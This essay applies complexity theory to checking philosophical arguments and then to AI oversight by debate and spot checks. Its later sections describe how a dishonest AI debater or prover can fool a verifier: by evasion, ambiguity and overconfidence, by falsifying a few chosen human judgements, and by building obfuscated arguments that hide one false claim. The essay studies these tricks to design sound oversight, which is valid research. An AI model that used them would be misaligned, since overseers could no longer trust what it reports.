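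"No view scores higher" is a statement about every possible division of the claims, and 100 claims can be divided in about 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If we treat each point as a claim and each link as a conflict, the most coherent view gives the best division of the network. A fast method for finding the most coherent view would therefore also solve MAX CUT quickly, and MAX CUT is itself NP-hard.

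Some cases are still easy. In the trolley example, nobody can accept both judgements, treat P1 and J1 alike, and separate P1 from J2. At least one of those four constraints must fail, and the lightest of them weighs 3, so no view can score more than 19 − 3 = 16. The best view scores 16, so this argument is a short certificate that no other view beats it. But the same reasoning doesn't always give the exact maximum. When the weight for J2 is 1, it shows only that no view scores more than 16, while the best one scores 15. If short certificates of this kind existed for every list of claims, NP and coNP would be equal.

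A weaker claim always has a certificate. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method for MAX CUT that guarantees, on average, at least 87.8% of the best possible score, and Thagard and Verbeurgt showed that it works for coherence too. The method also calculates an upper limit on the best score, so an author can prove that no rival beats a view by more than about 14%. That guarantee may be too loose to decide between views. In the trolley example, one view scores 15 and the other 16, so the lower score is 94% of the higher, but the views disagree about whether to push a man off a bridge.

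Another quick method is to change one claim at a time for as long as the score goes up. Someone who accepts only P1 and J1 has a score of 15, and the four possible single changes would lower it to 6, 10, 11 or 11. To reach 16, they would have to change their minds about three claims at once. Someone using this method could therefore confirm that every single change lowers their score and still not have the best view.

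Thagard and Verbeurgt report that quick methods did well on cases from science and law, some with more than 150 claims. In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, van Rooij and Wright object that Thagard and Verbeurgt's attempt to explain how people manage to think coherently contains conceptual confusions. Whoever is right about psychology, a verifier can't confirm that a method worked in a particular case just because it usually works.

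Debate handles the problem better. Alice presents her view, and Bob may answer with a better one. For example, if Alice accepts only P1 and J1, Bob can answer with the view that rejects only P1, and the judge adds up a column for each view and compares the totals. Two statements are enough, however long the list of claims is. Wei Dai suspected that no fixed number of rounds is enough for philosophy, but the holism in this model adds only one round to an ordinary certificate. However, Bob has to search for a better view, which is the NP-hard part, so his silence is good evidence that none exists only if he is very capable.

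Thagard and Verbeurgt note that the model also can't represent three or more claims that conflict only when taken together, as Arrhenius's conditions on population ethics do. Adding constraints on larger groups of claims would complicate the search, but a verifier could still check each constraint separately.

### Arguments that attack each other

Philosophers rarely put weights on their claims. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a simpler model that needs only a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Take these four:

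- A: Pushing the man is wrong, because it uses him as a means.
- B: Pushing him is right, because it saves more lives.
- C: It makes no moral difference whether anyone pushes him.
- D: A bystander has a moral reason to think before acting.

Dung calls a set of arguments admissible if its members don't attack one another and they attack every outside argument that attacks any of them. If arguments A and B attack each other, both attack C, and C attacks D, then A and D form an admissible set, because A attacks both B and C. B and D also form one, because B attacks both A and C. Adding any other argument to either set would create a conflict, so both sets are "preferred" in Dung's terms.

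A appears in one preferred set and D in both, so A is defensible while D seems to be something everyone should accept. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2002), in *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems*, explain that deciding whether an argument is defensible is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. A defensible argument has a short certificate, which is an admissible set that includes it. But to show that D is in every preferred set, one has to show that every admissible set without D is contained in a larger one. This claim has the form "for every X, there is a Y", which puts the problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that it is as hard as any problem of that form.

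Checking is easier if the attacks have a simple pattern. It can be hard when an odd number of arguments attack one another in a circle, as when each of three arguments attacks the next. Dunne and Bench-Capon point out that if there are no odd circles, anyone who thinks that D isn't in every preferred set can prove it with a single set that is easy to check. *QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (2018) describes another helpful condition, a network of attacks that looks roughly like a tree. The time needed then grows only in proportion to the number of arguments, although it grows extremely fast as the network becomes less tree-like. Fodor's view that anything may bear on anything else suggests that real systems of belief could be very unlike trees.

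Dunne and Bench-Capon had earlier studied how long disputes about such arguments last, in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes* (2001). A challenger attacks an argument, a defender must answer the latest attack, and either can go back and try another line of argument. If the argument is defensible, the shortest successful defence takes two moves for every supporting argument it needs. D needs only A, so the challenger plays C and the defender plays A, which ends the dispute.

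Showing that an argument isn't defensible may take exponentially many moves. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved this by translating disputes into formal proofs that don't use lemmas, which are results proved once and then reused. Logicians already knew that some statements have short proofs with lemmas but only enormous ones without them. So a debate that seems endless may be long because of its rules, and might have ended quickly if people had agreed to settle each recurring point once.

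Someone also has to compile the record of which arguments attack which. In *On the Complexity of Linking Deductive and Abstract Argument Systems*, Wooldridge, Dunne and Parsons (2006) found that, for arguments written out in logic, checking that every recorded attack is genuine is coNP-complete, and checking that none is missing is NP-complete.

### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

Neither model separates a person's principles from the judgements that those principles are supposed to explain. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built one that does. It has a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, with a fixed record of what follows from what. A person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the pool. The score combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

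- **Account** measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments.
- **Systematicity** is higher when a few principles imply a lot.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much of what the person originally believed has survived.

Beisbart and colleagues' main example has seven sentences, s1 to s7. The first, s1, implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. Someone starts by accepting s2, s3, s4 and s5, which are inconsistent. The best outcome is to adopt s1 as the only principle, accept everything it implies, and give up s2. Account and systematicity are then both 1. One of the seven sentences, s2, has gone from accepted to denied, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/7)² ≈ 0.98. With their weights, the total is 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.98 ≈ 0.998.

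Anyone can confirm that number, though in a large pool it can also be hard to work out what a theory implies, so a certificate might have to include derivations. But the model also shows that a high score may prove little. If the person starts by accepting s3 through s7, two outcomes tie for the best score, one based on s1 and the other on s2. A verifier who accepted every top-scoring theory would then accept both s1 and s2, which contradict each other.

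Beisbart and colleagues also simulated how a person might reach equilibrium. The person picks the best theory for their current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes, which always happens eventually. The process ended at a top-scoring state in 95% of 500 simulations with random starting points, and in 88% of another 500 with varied weights. Most of these people would be right to think they had found the best view, but the rest couldn't tell from the process itself that they hadn't.

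Larger tests were less encouraging. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tried four versions of the model on pools of 12 to 18 sentences and found that the results depended too much on the set-up to support any general conclusion. Two versions saved time by considering only small changes, but they became less likely to end at a top-scoring state as the pools grew. The report's closing chapter, *Summary*, mentions a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem that uses 25 sentences. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or have no view on it, so the original method would have to compare 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments at every revision.

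Even if everyone could find an equilibrium, they might not find the same one. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model, in which every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Communities still had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria.

### Rewriting a check of the whole as many small ones

Adding up a score is easy to divide into parts. Two theorems show that other tests of coherence are also easier to divide than they seem, as long as a computer can carry them out. This holds even if, as a holist might argue, real coherence is subtler than a score and testing it means considering everything at once.

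Dunne and Bench-Capon call a set of arguments stable if its members don't attack one another and together they attack everything outside the set. Stability is a property of the whole set, but it amounts to a list of small conditions. In their small example with arguments A, B, C and D, a stable set must not contain both A and B, both A and C, both B and C, or both C and D. It must contain at least one of A and B, at least one of A, B and C, and at least one of C and D. The set of A and D meets all seven conditions, and each condition involves at most three arguments.

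In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every efficient check can be broken into small local checks. Their method can be described using a record of a computer's entire memory after each step of a calculation, with one row per step. Each entry depends only on a few neighbouring entries in the row above, because a simple computer changes only one small part of its memory at a time. The whole record is therefore correct if and only if every small window of neighbouring entries is correct. For example, a program could compare each of a person's beliefs with all the others and calculate one overall mark. The mark would depend on every belief, but a verifier could still check the record of the calculation one window at a time.

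Checking the whole record of a calculation would take a long time. For a calculation with 1,000 steps and 1,000 units of memory, the record has a million entries, and a dishonest prover might need to falsify only one of them. A verifier who checked only one small, randomly chosen group of neighboring entries would almost certainly miss it.

The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several others proved in 1992, removes this problem. A prover can rewrite any such record so that the verifier needs to read only a few bits of it, chosen at random. If the claim is true, the prover can write a proof that always passes. If the claim is false, whatever the prover writes will fail at least half the time. After 20 independent checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is below one in a million. The new proof is only polynomially longer than the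 old record.

The main idea is to spread every error across the whole proof. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomial curves of degree 100 meet at most 100 times. Suppose the prover turns the record into such a curve and writes down its height at 10,000 points. Changing one entry in the record gives a different curve, so the height changes at 9,900 or more of those points, and a random check will probably land on one of them. The verifier must also test that the numbers come from one curve and that the record follows the rules. These tests also take only a few random checks.

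The PCP theorem therefore gives holists less support than they might expect, because a verifier may need to look at only a few bits of a proof even when the claim's justification depends on the whole system. The theorem covers claims in NP, such as "this view scores 16", but gives no short proof that no view scores higher. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that a powerful prover can convince a verifier even of that by answering its questions, but, as with Merlin and the two networks, the answers convince only the person who asked the questions.

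The other limit is that the verifier saves effort on the proof but still has to know the full claim being proved. To check that a view scores 16, they need the complete list of constraints and weights, which would be enormous for all of someone's beliefs. In some versions of the theorem, the verifier reads only a little of the list too, but then they learn only that the list is close to one for which the claim is true. That isn't enough for the trolley example, where changing one weight from 3 to 1 reversed the verdict.

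### Whether philosophy meets the conditions

These theorems apply only if there is a formal test that a program could run and a closed list of the claims that matter. Some philosophical questions meet both conditions, such as whether Gödel's axioms are consistent or whether a given table of weights favours pushing the man.

For most questions, only part of the test can be made formal, at best. A program can add up the weights in the trolley example, but it can't show that 4 is the right weight for the conflict between P1 and J2. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) also treats arguments as a network, assigns weights for how consistent the parts are, and looks for the best division. Automation makes the result easier to reproduce, but someone who disagrees with the weights has no reason to accept it.

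In *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, Dunne and Bench-Capon attach a value to each argument, such as saving lives or respecting persons, and let audiences rank the values differently. An audience that puts saving lives first can dismiss A's attack on B. Once an audience's ranking is fixed, questions that are usually hard to compute become easy. But people who disagree about pushing the man often disagree about that ranking, and more computing power wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

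The closed list is a more serious problem. Beisbart and colleagues assume that all the relevant sentences are in the pool from the beginning, but philosophers regularly add new ones. Thomson, for example, described a case in which the side track loops back towards the five people, so that diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Many people think that diverting is still right. If this judgement (J3) agrees with P1, conflicts with P2 and has some support of its own, each with weight 2, then the old winner, which rejects only P1, scores at most 20. Accepting P1, J1 and J3 scores 21, so a single new case reverses the verdict on pushing the man. The certificate for the old score of 16 is still correct, but only for the pool without J3.

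When the list of claims was closed, the debate between Alice and Bob needed only two statements. If Bob can introduce a new claim, J3, Alice should be allowed to answer with one of her own, and then nothing guarantees that they will finish. This is much closer to Dai's picture of philosophy, and it comes from the open list, not from holism.

Philosophers could agree to close the list for a particular dispute, as courts do when they stop admitting evidence. They would still need someone to judge whether J3 is right and how much it should count. That person would act as an oracle, because nobody can write out the steps of such a judgement for a verifier to check, and the PCP theorem can fail when a test relies on an oracle's answers.

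## What changes when human judgement decides the steps

When a person has to judge whether it is wrong to push the man off the bridge, complexity theorists model that person as an oracle. An algorithm can ask the oracle a question and get a yes or no in one step, without learning how the oracle reached it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement this way, along with anything else a program can consult but not inspect, such as a search engine or a camera.

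In this model, the provers can also consult the oracle, which for an AI system means predicting what a person would say. Only the verifier's questions count as human effort, because only those go to real people.

A theorem about proofs relativises if it stays true whenever the prover and verifier have access to the same oracle. Some of the best-known theorems don't relativise, so they guarantee nothing when a person has to judge some of the steps.

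### Why one prover is no longer enough

Shamir proved that a verifier can confirm any answer in PSPACE by questioning one powerful prover. The theorem is called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proof". Its proof turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual answers for 0 and 1, but they can also be calculated for other numbers. For example, if x is 3 and y is 5, "x or y" is −7.

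The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials. As with the PCP theorem, a false claim will probably fail when the verifier tests it at random numbers. At the end, the verifier must evaluate the original formula at those numbers, which is easy for anyone who has the formula.

Suppose that part of the formula is a person's verdict on whether to divert the trolley, given whether the one person on the side track agreed to be there (x) and whether the other five ignored a warning (y). A person can judge all four cases. But the verifier would need a verdict for values such as x = 37 and y = 94, which don't correspond to any case.

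A cleverer proof wouldn't help. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that for an oracle with random answers, IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability 1. The PCP theorem also fails for some oracles. The theorem's local checks rely on a known rule for each step of a calculation, and the verifier has no such rule for a person's answers. If the prover writes "no" where the judge would say "yes", and calculates correctly from there, no rule the verifier could check would reveal the error.

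In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (ROM means "random oracle model"), Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) also proved that no general method can verify computations that consult a random oracle while querying it far fewer times than the computation does. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover and the proof only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power, a standard cryptographers often accept.

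For example, suppose a computation queries the oracle a million times and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Reversing any one answer changes the result. A dishonest prover can therefore reverse one answer and otherwise behave exactly as an honest prover would if that answer were real. The verifier can detect this only by asking the oracle that question. If it asks 1,000 of the million questions, its chance of including the right one is about 1 in 1,000.

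### How a second prover helps

In a debate, a second prover can tell the verifier which question to ask. The 2018 theorem about debate and PSPACE relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle. This is because the provers can take turns without knowing how the verifier reaches its judgements, and the verifier only has to judge the final position, which is an ordinary one.

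That theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted an honest debater to need little more computation than the work itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power. They call their version doubly-efficient debate. Both debaters have the instructions for some piece of work, which may include questions that need human judgement. The simplest version has three steps:

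1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including what she thinks a person would answer to each question.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step against the earlier entries it depends on, which takes at most one human judgement. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself and comparing his steps with hers. If all her steps are right, Bob has no error to point out. In this model, lying is provably harder than refuting a lie, as the 2018 proposal required.

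If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T. The judge's time grows only with log T and the length of a single question, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the judge must read when the steps are simple logical operations. If there are about a million operations, Bob needs 20 binary digits to identify one of them. The judge reads those 20 digits, plus one digit each for Alice's result and the operation's two inputs, for a total of 23.

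Alice must not be able to change her record after she hears Bob's objection. The protocol prevents this by letting the judge question copies of each debater that can't communicate with one another. This is easy to arrange with AI systems but not with philosophers.

Human judgements also vary from person to person, so in one version Alice gives a probability for each human answer. Suppose she is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She might give a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people and checks whether about 75% of them find one.

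The number of people needed depends on how much small shifts in these probabilities could affect the final result, which the theorem measures with a number K. It doesn't depend on the length of the review. When K is 1, the protocol's formulas require Alice's figure to be right to within 1/600 and the judge to collect about 20 million ratings. A practical version would have to accept a much rougher check.

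All this assumes that the work divides into steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about this research, considers the objection that some work may not. It replies that people and AI systems both carry out computations, and that under the extended Church-Turing thesis, a simple standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the thesis is true, the work should divide in principle, but perhaps into far too many steps. If the slowdown squared the number of steps, an AI system's 100,000 steps would become 10 billion for people. Alice could write out only the parts that Bob disputes, but then her argument might contain an error that neither of them can locate.

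Some philosophical steps are easier to judge on their own than others. After reading one short story, people can judge whether Smith's belief about the ten coins is justified. But Lewis's question of whether a theory is worth accepting despite its implausible consequences may depend on everything else a person believes, so a judge who sees only that step and a few earlier ones would miss most of what matters.

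### One prover and many spot checks

Debate also assumes that both debaters have the same abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic. They wanted a method that needs only one prover and assumes nothing about its honesty. Barbara and colleagues had shown that no such method works for every computation, so Chen, Kalai and Xi looked for and found two special cases where one does.

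The first is a robust computation, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. In one of their protocols, the prover lists every human judgement that the computation uses and sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents the prover from changing it later. The prover also proves that the conclusion follows from the listed answers. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so ordinary proof methods are enough. The verifier then picks some judgements at random and asks a person about each one.

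If the conclusion would stay the same after changes to any 5% of the answers, it can be false only if more than 5% of them are wrong. The chance that 60 random checks miss every wrong answer is then below 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But if a single wrong answer in 1,000 can change the conclusion, the same 60 checks will probably miss it.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
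|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.99% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

These numbers are the same for a list of 10,000 judgements as for a list of 10 million.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, removed the need for the fingerprint. The verifier saves a copy of the AI system's state and restores it after each question, so no answer can depend on earlier questions. In a small experiment that used a handwritten-digit recogniser as the oracle, the verifier needed a median of about 76 questions. The largest computation it checked would have taken 67 million. The method fails if the system can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore.

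The other special case in *How to Avoid Debate* is an oracle whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs only one question, because a single false answer would change the polynomial almost everywhere. A computer can put a database into this form by calculating values for extra points that aren't in the original. A person's judgement doesn't come in this form, since the one question would usually be about an extra point like x = 37, which doesn't correspond to anything a person could judge.

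Robustness is therefore the more promising condition for human judgement. Chen and colleagues argue that it is also a natural one, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Simple repetition doesn't achieve this. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and the verifier's rules require five people's answers for each step, there are 5,000 answers. A dishonest prover can reverse one step by misreporting three of its five answers. Those three are 0.06% of the total, and 60 random checks would find one of them less than 4% of the time. The majority vote protects the argument against people's accidental mistakes but not against a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. Chen and colleagues list how redundancy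 could make tasks robust among their open problems.

### Robust and fragile arguments in philosophy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a rule of debate. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and that 66 of them do. If most of the papers don't support it, at least 17 of those 66 reports are false, so Bob has a better than 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one if he checks one at random. But if Alice reports only 50, a single false report would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rule lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses.

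Bob doesn't need to know which reports are false. Alice can break a disputed report into smaller claims, then break down one of those, and so on until they reach a claim that a person can judge. If the conclusion is false, with three levels like the first example, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false claim in each attempt. About 190 attempts would catch a false conclusion 95% of the time, while checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better for such arguments while human judgement remains a black box. They suggest that doing better might require someone to "read the code" of human judgement.

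None of these papers is about philosophy, so applying their distinction to philosophical arguments is analysis, not a proved result. Some arguments in ethics seem robust. Suppose someone claims that a principle agrees with most people's judgements in 800 of 1,000 varied cases. For the true number to be below 500, more than 300 of the reported matches would have to be false, and checking 60 of the reported matches would almost certainly reveal a false one.

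Rawls's argument for his theory of justice may also be robust, since it relies on many considerations that support one another and might survive the loss of a few. If so, holism could make a theory easier to check. But the considerations may not be equally important. If a theory conflicts with the judgement that racial discrimination is unjust, agreement on 100 minor points won't make up for that, and a random check would probably miss the conflict. Li and colleagues deal with this by having Bob check the more important claims more often, but this works only if the debaters agree on how important each claim is.

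One counterexample is enough to refute a definition or any other general claim. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief fits most ordinary cases. If it failed in one case out of 1,000, a verifier with 60 random checks would probably accept it. Debate suits such claims much better, because Bob can present a case like Smith's and the judge has to consider only that one.

Many philosophical arguments are fragile but short. The longer version of Anselm's argument fails if any of its three premises is false, but a judge can consider all three, so random sampling saves no work. The difficulty is in judging each premise correctly.

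### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

Each of these protocols tests whether a prover has reported human judgement correctly, not whether that judgement is correct. At best, a verifier learns what people would conclude if they judged every step themselves.

Asking more people helps if their mistakes are independent. A majority of five people who are each right 80% of the time will be right 94% of the time. But if all five share the same bias, asking another thousand people who share it won't help. Britain's AI Security Institute lists cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the likely sources of such shared errors.

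An honest debater can't easily correct a mistake that the judge also makes. Suppose Alice correctly predicts the judge's mistaken verdict and writes it down. Bob may know the verdict is wrong, but if he challenges it, the judge will make the same mistake and rule for Alice. If Alice writes down the correct verdict instead, Bob can challenge it and win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate could work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a partial remedy. Suppose we believe that people are wrong about at most 5% of questions, but we don't know which ones. Bob may then choose up to 5% of all questions and replace the human answers with any others. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if some argument for her claim holds up under every such replacement.

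For example, if there are 1,000 equally common questions, Bob can replace the answers to 50. If Alice's argument needs a majority of 200 judgements and 160 support her, Bob can reduce that to 110, and she still wins. If she relies on ten judgements that all have to be right, he needs to replace only one. Irving's rule therefore favours the same robust arguments that suit spot checks, but it protects the verifier from mistaken human judgements rather than from a prover who misreports them.

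Irving points out that measuring a 5% error rate on the questions people normally face doesn't guarantee a low error rate in debates. If people in a slave-owning society are right about 950 of 1,000 everyday moral questions, and the other 50 are all about slavery, then nearly every question in a debate about abolishing slavery might be one of those 50. Debaters who want to win also have a reason to steer towards questions that people get wrong.

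Bob also has to choose which answers to replace before he sees how the debate goes. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. The judge can ask Cliff whether he would reject a particular answer, and can test him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate when many questions have no known correct answers. Irving gave two suggestions. One is to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger teams with more expertise and time. The other is to let Bob replace more and more answers until the AI systems stop making progress on their task, then reduce the number a little. Irving admitted that the second "isn't amazing". The first assumes that more careful judgement is closer to the truth, which is plausible for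 finding flaws in caffeine studies but less certain in ethics, since Aristotle thought about slavery at length and defended it.

Dai also worried that the rule could make debates about narrow subjects impossible to win. He imagined an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of those the oracle can answer, so Bob can replace every useful answer. Irving's reply didn't address this example. The same thing could happen in philosophy. Questions about free will are a tiny fraction of the questions people answer, so Bob could perhaps replace every judgement about free will, and Alice might then never win a debate about it, even when she was right. Counting only questions about free will would prevent this, but then the judges would need an estimate of how often people get those questions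 wrong.

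## Long arguments with an error that nobody can locate

A long argument can mislead even a judge who is right about nearly every question, because small chances of error add up. David Hume made a version of this point in "Of Scepticism with Regard to Reason", in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He granted that the rules of mathematics are certain but argued that people make mistakes when they apply them. Anyone who finishes a proof should therefore ask how often their reasoning has gone wrong before, and the answer can only be a probability. As Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, this probability also depends on how simple or intricate the question is. Hume gave the example of merchants, who don't trust a long sum just because arithmetic is infallible, even though a long sum is only a series of short ones.

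Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For ten steps it would be 90%, and for 1,000 steps about 1 in 23,000. But checking helps a lot. Hume noticed that mathematicians become surer of a proof each time they go over it, and surer still when their friends approve. If a second reader corrects nine out of ten errors, each step is right 99.9% of the time, and the chance that all 100 are right rises to 90%.

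Hume thought that further reflection would undo this. He argued that an estimate of one's own reliability is also fallible, so it needs correcting, and so does the correction, until no confidence is left. But a correction can raise confidence as well as lower it. Even if every correction lowered it, confidence could stay high, since the product 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … never drops below 0.98. Thomas Reid, a contemporary critic of Hume, devoted a chapter to the argument in *Reasoning*, one of his essays of 1785.

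### Chains and cables

Charles Peirce thought philosophical reasoning should be like a cable rather than a chain. A chain, he wrote, is no stronger than its weakest link, while the fibres of a cable may be "ever so slender, provided they are sufficiently numerous and intimately connected" (quoted in Haack, *From the Chain to the Cable*). A long chain of uncertain steps is even less reliable than its weakest step. In the example above, each step is 99% reliable, but the whole chain is only 37% reliable.

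An argument built like a cable, from independent lines of evidence, can tolerate errors in some of them. Suppose 11 such lines bear on a yes-or-no question, and each points to the right answer 70% of the time. A majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. If the argument were instead a chain of 11 steps, each with an independent 70% chance of being right, all the steps would be right only about 2% of the time.

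The 92% figure assumes that the 11 lines are independent. Suppose they all rely on one assumption, which has an 80% chance of being true. If it's false, all 11 are wrong. If it's true, each is right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority is now right only about 80% of the time, and adding a thousand more lines that rely on the same assumption wouldn't raise that above 80%.

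Many of the considerations that philosophers offer for a claim may not be independent of each other. Someone might support the judgement that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others with ten similar judgements, such as that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five with the organs. If all of these come from a single aversion to hands-on violence, they will be right or wrong together. Norman Daniels asked for something closer to independence. He wanted background theories to have support that didn't come from the moral judgements they were meant to test. But philosophers rarely know why a judgement seems right to them, so they can't easily tell whether two judgements have the same source.

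(Dependence has the opposite effect on a chain. If one misunderstood word tends to spoil 20 steps at once, the errors are concentrated in fewer arguments, and more than 37% of the 100-step arguments will have none.)

### Debates about physics

People can know that an argument probably contains an error without knowing where it is. In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran into this problem while testing whether debate could help people judge questions they didn't understand. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube with a large air bubble melts in the water. An honest debater defended the right answer, a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose between them. The team wanted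 judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

Their early debates had few rules and often failed, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. The team changed the rules each time they found a trick that worked for the dishonest debater.

| Problem | What the dishonest debater does | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Ignores a question or pretends not to understand it | Each round focuses on one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
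| Misleading implications | Makes true claims that together suggest a false answer | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Ambiguity | Changes the meaning of a phrase when challenged | Debaters can question an earlier copy of their opponent |
| Looping | Keeps returning to the same question | Choosing what to debate next costs points |
| Overconfidence | Says 99.99% when the honest figure is 98%, and so looks better 98% of the time | The score depends on how accurate the probabilities are |

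Ambiguity was a problem even for simple words. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone displaces more water, but the ice and the trapped air together do not. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either one, depending on which step the opponent attacked. Questioning an earlier copy of the debater prevents this, because the copy has no information about which step is under attack. Since nobody can copy a person, one version of the rule brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

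None of these rules helped with an argument that neither debater fully understood. In one debate, Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that it squirts equally far from both if there is no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that it squirts farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

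Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called such arguments "obfuscated" and reported in December 2020 that they could apparently construct one for every physics question they were studying. They had mostly tested the arguments on themselves and their collaborators, and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Their work is good evidence that people can make such arguments, but it doesn't show how often an expert seeing one for the first time would fail to find the error.

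### One false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks another claim A with about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. It is the second if A is true, because F is false, and the first otherwise.

The debater can split each of the two claims again in a similar way. "A" becomes "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A", where B is another claim with even odds of being true. There are now four claims, and still only one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and checking 60 of them at random would find the false one about 6% of the time. The honest debater knows that something is wrong, but each claim considered alone is almost certainly true.

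Factoring gives a more concrete example. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is composite, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factor between 1 and some number X, and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. An honest debater can prove that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could always identify a false claim could use that ability to keep narrowing the range, and would soon find a factor.

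Judges would have an easier task if honest arguments looked different from dishonest ones. They do in this example, because the proof that the test works is much easier to examine than the search for factors, but in the physics debates they often didn't. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. An opponent could say that these arguments, too, probably contained an error somewhere.

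Long arguments with an error that nobody can locate make debate a much weaker substitute for certificates. The PSPACE theorem doesn't cover debaters with limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that with such debaters a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the verifier can also make random checks. Roughly, the argument has to be short enough for a debater to write out in full, as a certificate must be.

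*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way for the honest debater, Bob, to challenge the argument of the dishonest debater, Alice, without finding the error. He could multiply two large primes and ask a copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently says no and he knows that there is one, he has caught her claiming knowledge she doesn't have. But she could say that she doesn't know, and the researchers had no general way to decide when two problems are similar enough for that answer to count against her. For some problems, Bob also couldn't make a convincing copy whose answer he knew.

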